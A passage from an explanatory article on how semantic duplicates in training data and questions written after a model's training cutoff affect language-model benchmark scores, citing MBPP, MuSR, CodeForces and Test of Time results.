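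They found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. Standard filters removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

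Checking only the nearest neighbour would have missed most of the CodeForces duplicates, since the most similar training item was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the problems. The other duplicates were further down the list of 100 matches checked in each of five training datasets. Between 60 and 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so even a very high similarity doesn't guarantee that two items pose the same task.

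Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pre-training data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches would raise the figures, and they add up quickly because a single match is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If a judge wrongly accepted 1.4% of candidates at random, checking 100 candidates per problem would flag about 76% of the problems even if no duplicates existed. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The second check should have caught many such errors, but the CodeForces figure is still less certain than the one for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates.

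*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a way to search much larger collections, of around a trillion words, for short passages whose words are similar or identical to those of a test question. Across seven benchmarks, the paper lists 36 cases that only this kind of search flagged, and checks by hand confirmed that several contained the content of the question. The matches are ten tokens long, so the method is better suited to finding reworded facts than to finding programs that do the same job in different ways.

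### What the duplicates do to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this for MBPP and for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Exact copies and semantic duplicates came with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors of 2 to 3.5 points:

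| Extra training | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Most similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions whose duplicates it had never trained on. It must therefore have learned something general about MuSR questions, perhaps partly from the reasoning in Claude's solutions. Its score on another set of detective stories did not rise. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, but the second test is weak evidence because the model's initial score of 28% was already close to the 24% or so expected from guessing. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did improve accuracy on a related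 test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and some versions lowered the score.

The last row of the table suggests that similar text brings little benefit unless it poses the same task. The MuSR result is weak evidence for this, because even the most similar texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and were nothing like MuSR questions. The MBPP result is more informative because its similar texts were much closer.

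To see whether realistic amounts of duplication matter, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate a given MBPP question, based on finding that about 40% of the closest 0.1% were duplicates. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other MuSR questions was higher than after training on ordinary examples alone, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

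The rate is realistic for each question, but duplicates of one benchmark made up 5% of the training examples, which is a large share. The rate also came from MBPP, whose short programming exercises have many equivalents on the web, while the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the model trained on ordinary examples fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. Still, the experiment shows that a score can rise by ten points without any copy of a test question in the training data.

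Whether this is a problem depends on what the score is for. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training. Someone who needs short Python programs has no reason to mind that a model was trained on thousands of them. But the score then poorly predicts how the model will do on programs that few people have written before.

### Questions written after the training cutoff

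Outsiders can't search private training data, but they often know roughly when it ends, a date called the training cutoff. A question published after the cutoff cannot have been in the data word for word. LiveCodeBench, which collects programming problems, and LiveBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, use dated questions for this reason. Researchers also compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff, and often treat a drop as a sign that the model memorised some of the older ones.

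Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that this sign depends heavily on how the questions are written. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from them into problems that take at least five steps to solve. They then tested eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, on the 1,643 problems that remained after checks.

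Accuracy did not generally drop after the cutoff. Across the eight models and two subjects, it was on average 2.2 points higher on problems from later papers (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). Zhang and colleagues can't explain the rise, but they suggest that the growing number of preprints may include more trivial results, which would make the later problems easier. Such a change in difficulty could also hide a real drop.

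They then made a simpler kind of question by deleting important terms from the papers' abstracts and asking models to fill them in. On abstracts from an earlier collection of mathematics papers, accuracy did fall after the cutoff:

| Model | Before the cutoff (%) | After the cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1 | 41.5 |

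On 400 papers from the study's own collection, the drops were only 0.7 to 2.3 points, which may be due to chance. o4-mini also reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on original problems published after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but this pattern disappeared on the reworded versions. For multiple-choice questions about news events, rewording reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 into a gain of 2.8.

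A drop therefore suggests that models recognise the wording of older questions, but the absence of a drop doesn't prove that the material is new to them. Zhang and colleagues showed this with 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B. For each question, they ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. The paper a question was based on ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step problems.

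Rewriting the problems may hide contamination that still raises the score, or it may remove most of the benefit of having trained on the source, in which case the rewritten problems are the better test. The low influence of the source papers favours the second possibility, but 40 papers and one fairly small model are not enough to settle it.

A recent date is also a poor substitute for distance. A new exercise about flattening a nested list would have duplicates in almost any large collection of code, and an old question about an obscure topic may resemble nothing in the training data. Dated questions are useful because they rule out exact copies, but that protection ends when developers train a new model on data that includes them. AntiLeakBench builds its questions from facts that changed after the cutoff, so old training data can't contain the answers, although the form of the questions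 may still be familiar.

Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one, provided the model scores well above chance on both. If a new model gains ten points on the main benchmark and none on the other, it has probably learned something specific to the main one. This comparison requires no access to the training data, but it can't detect a problem that affects both benchmarks equally. They also recommend that people who build training collections filter them for semantic duplicates and report how many they find. A company could do this without publishing the data.
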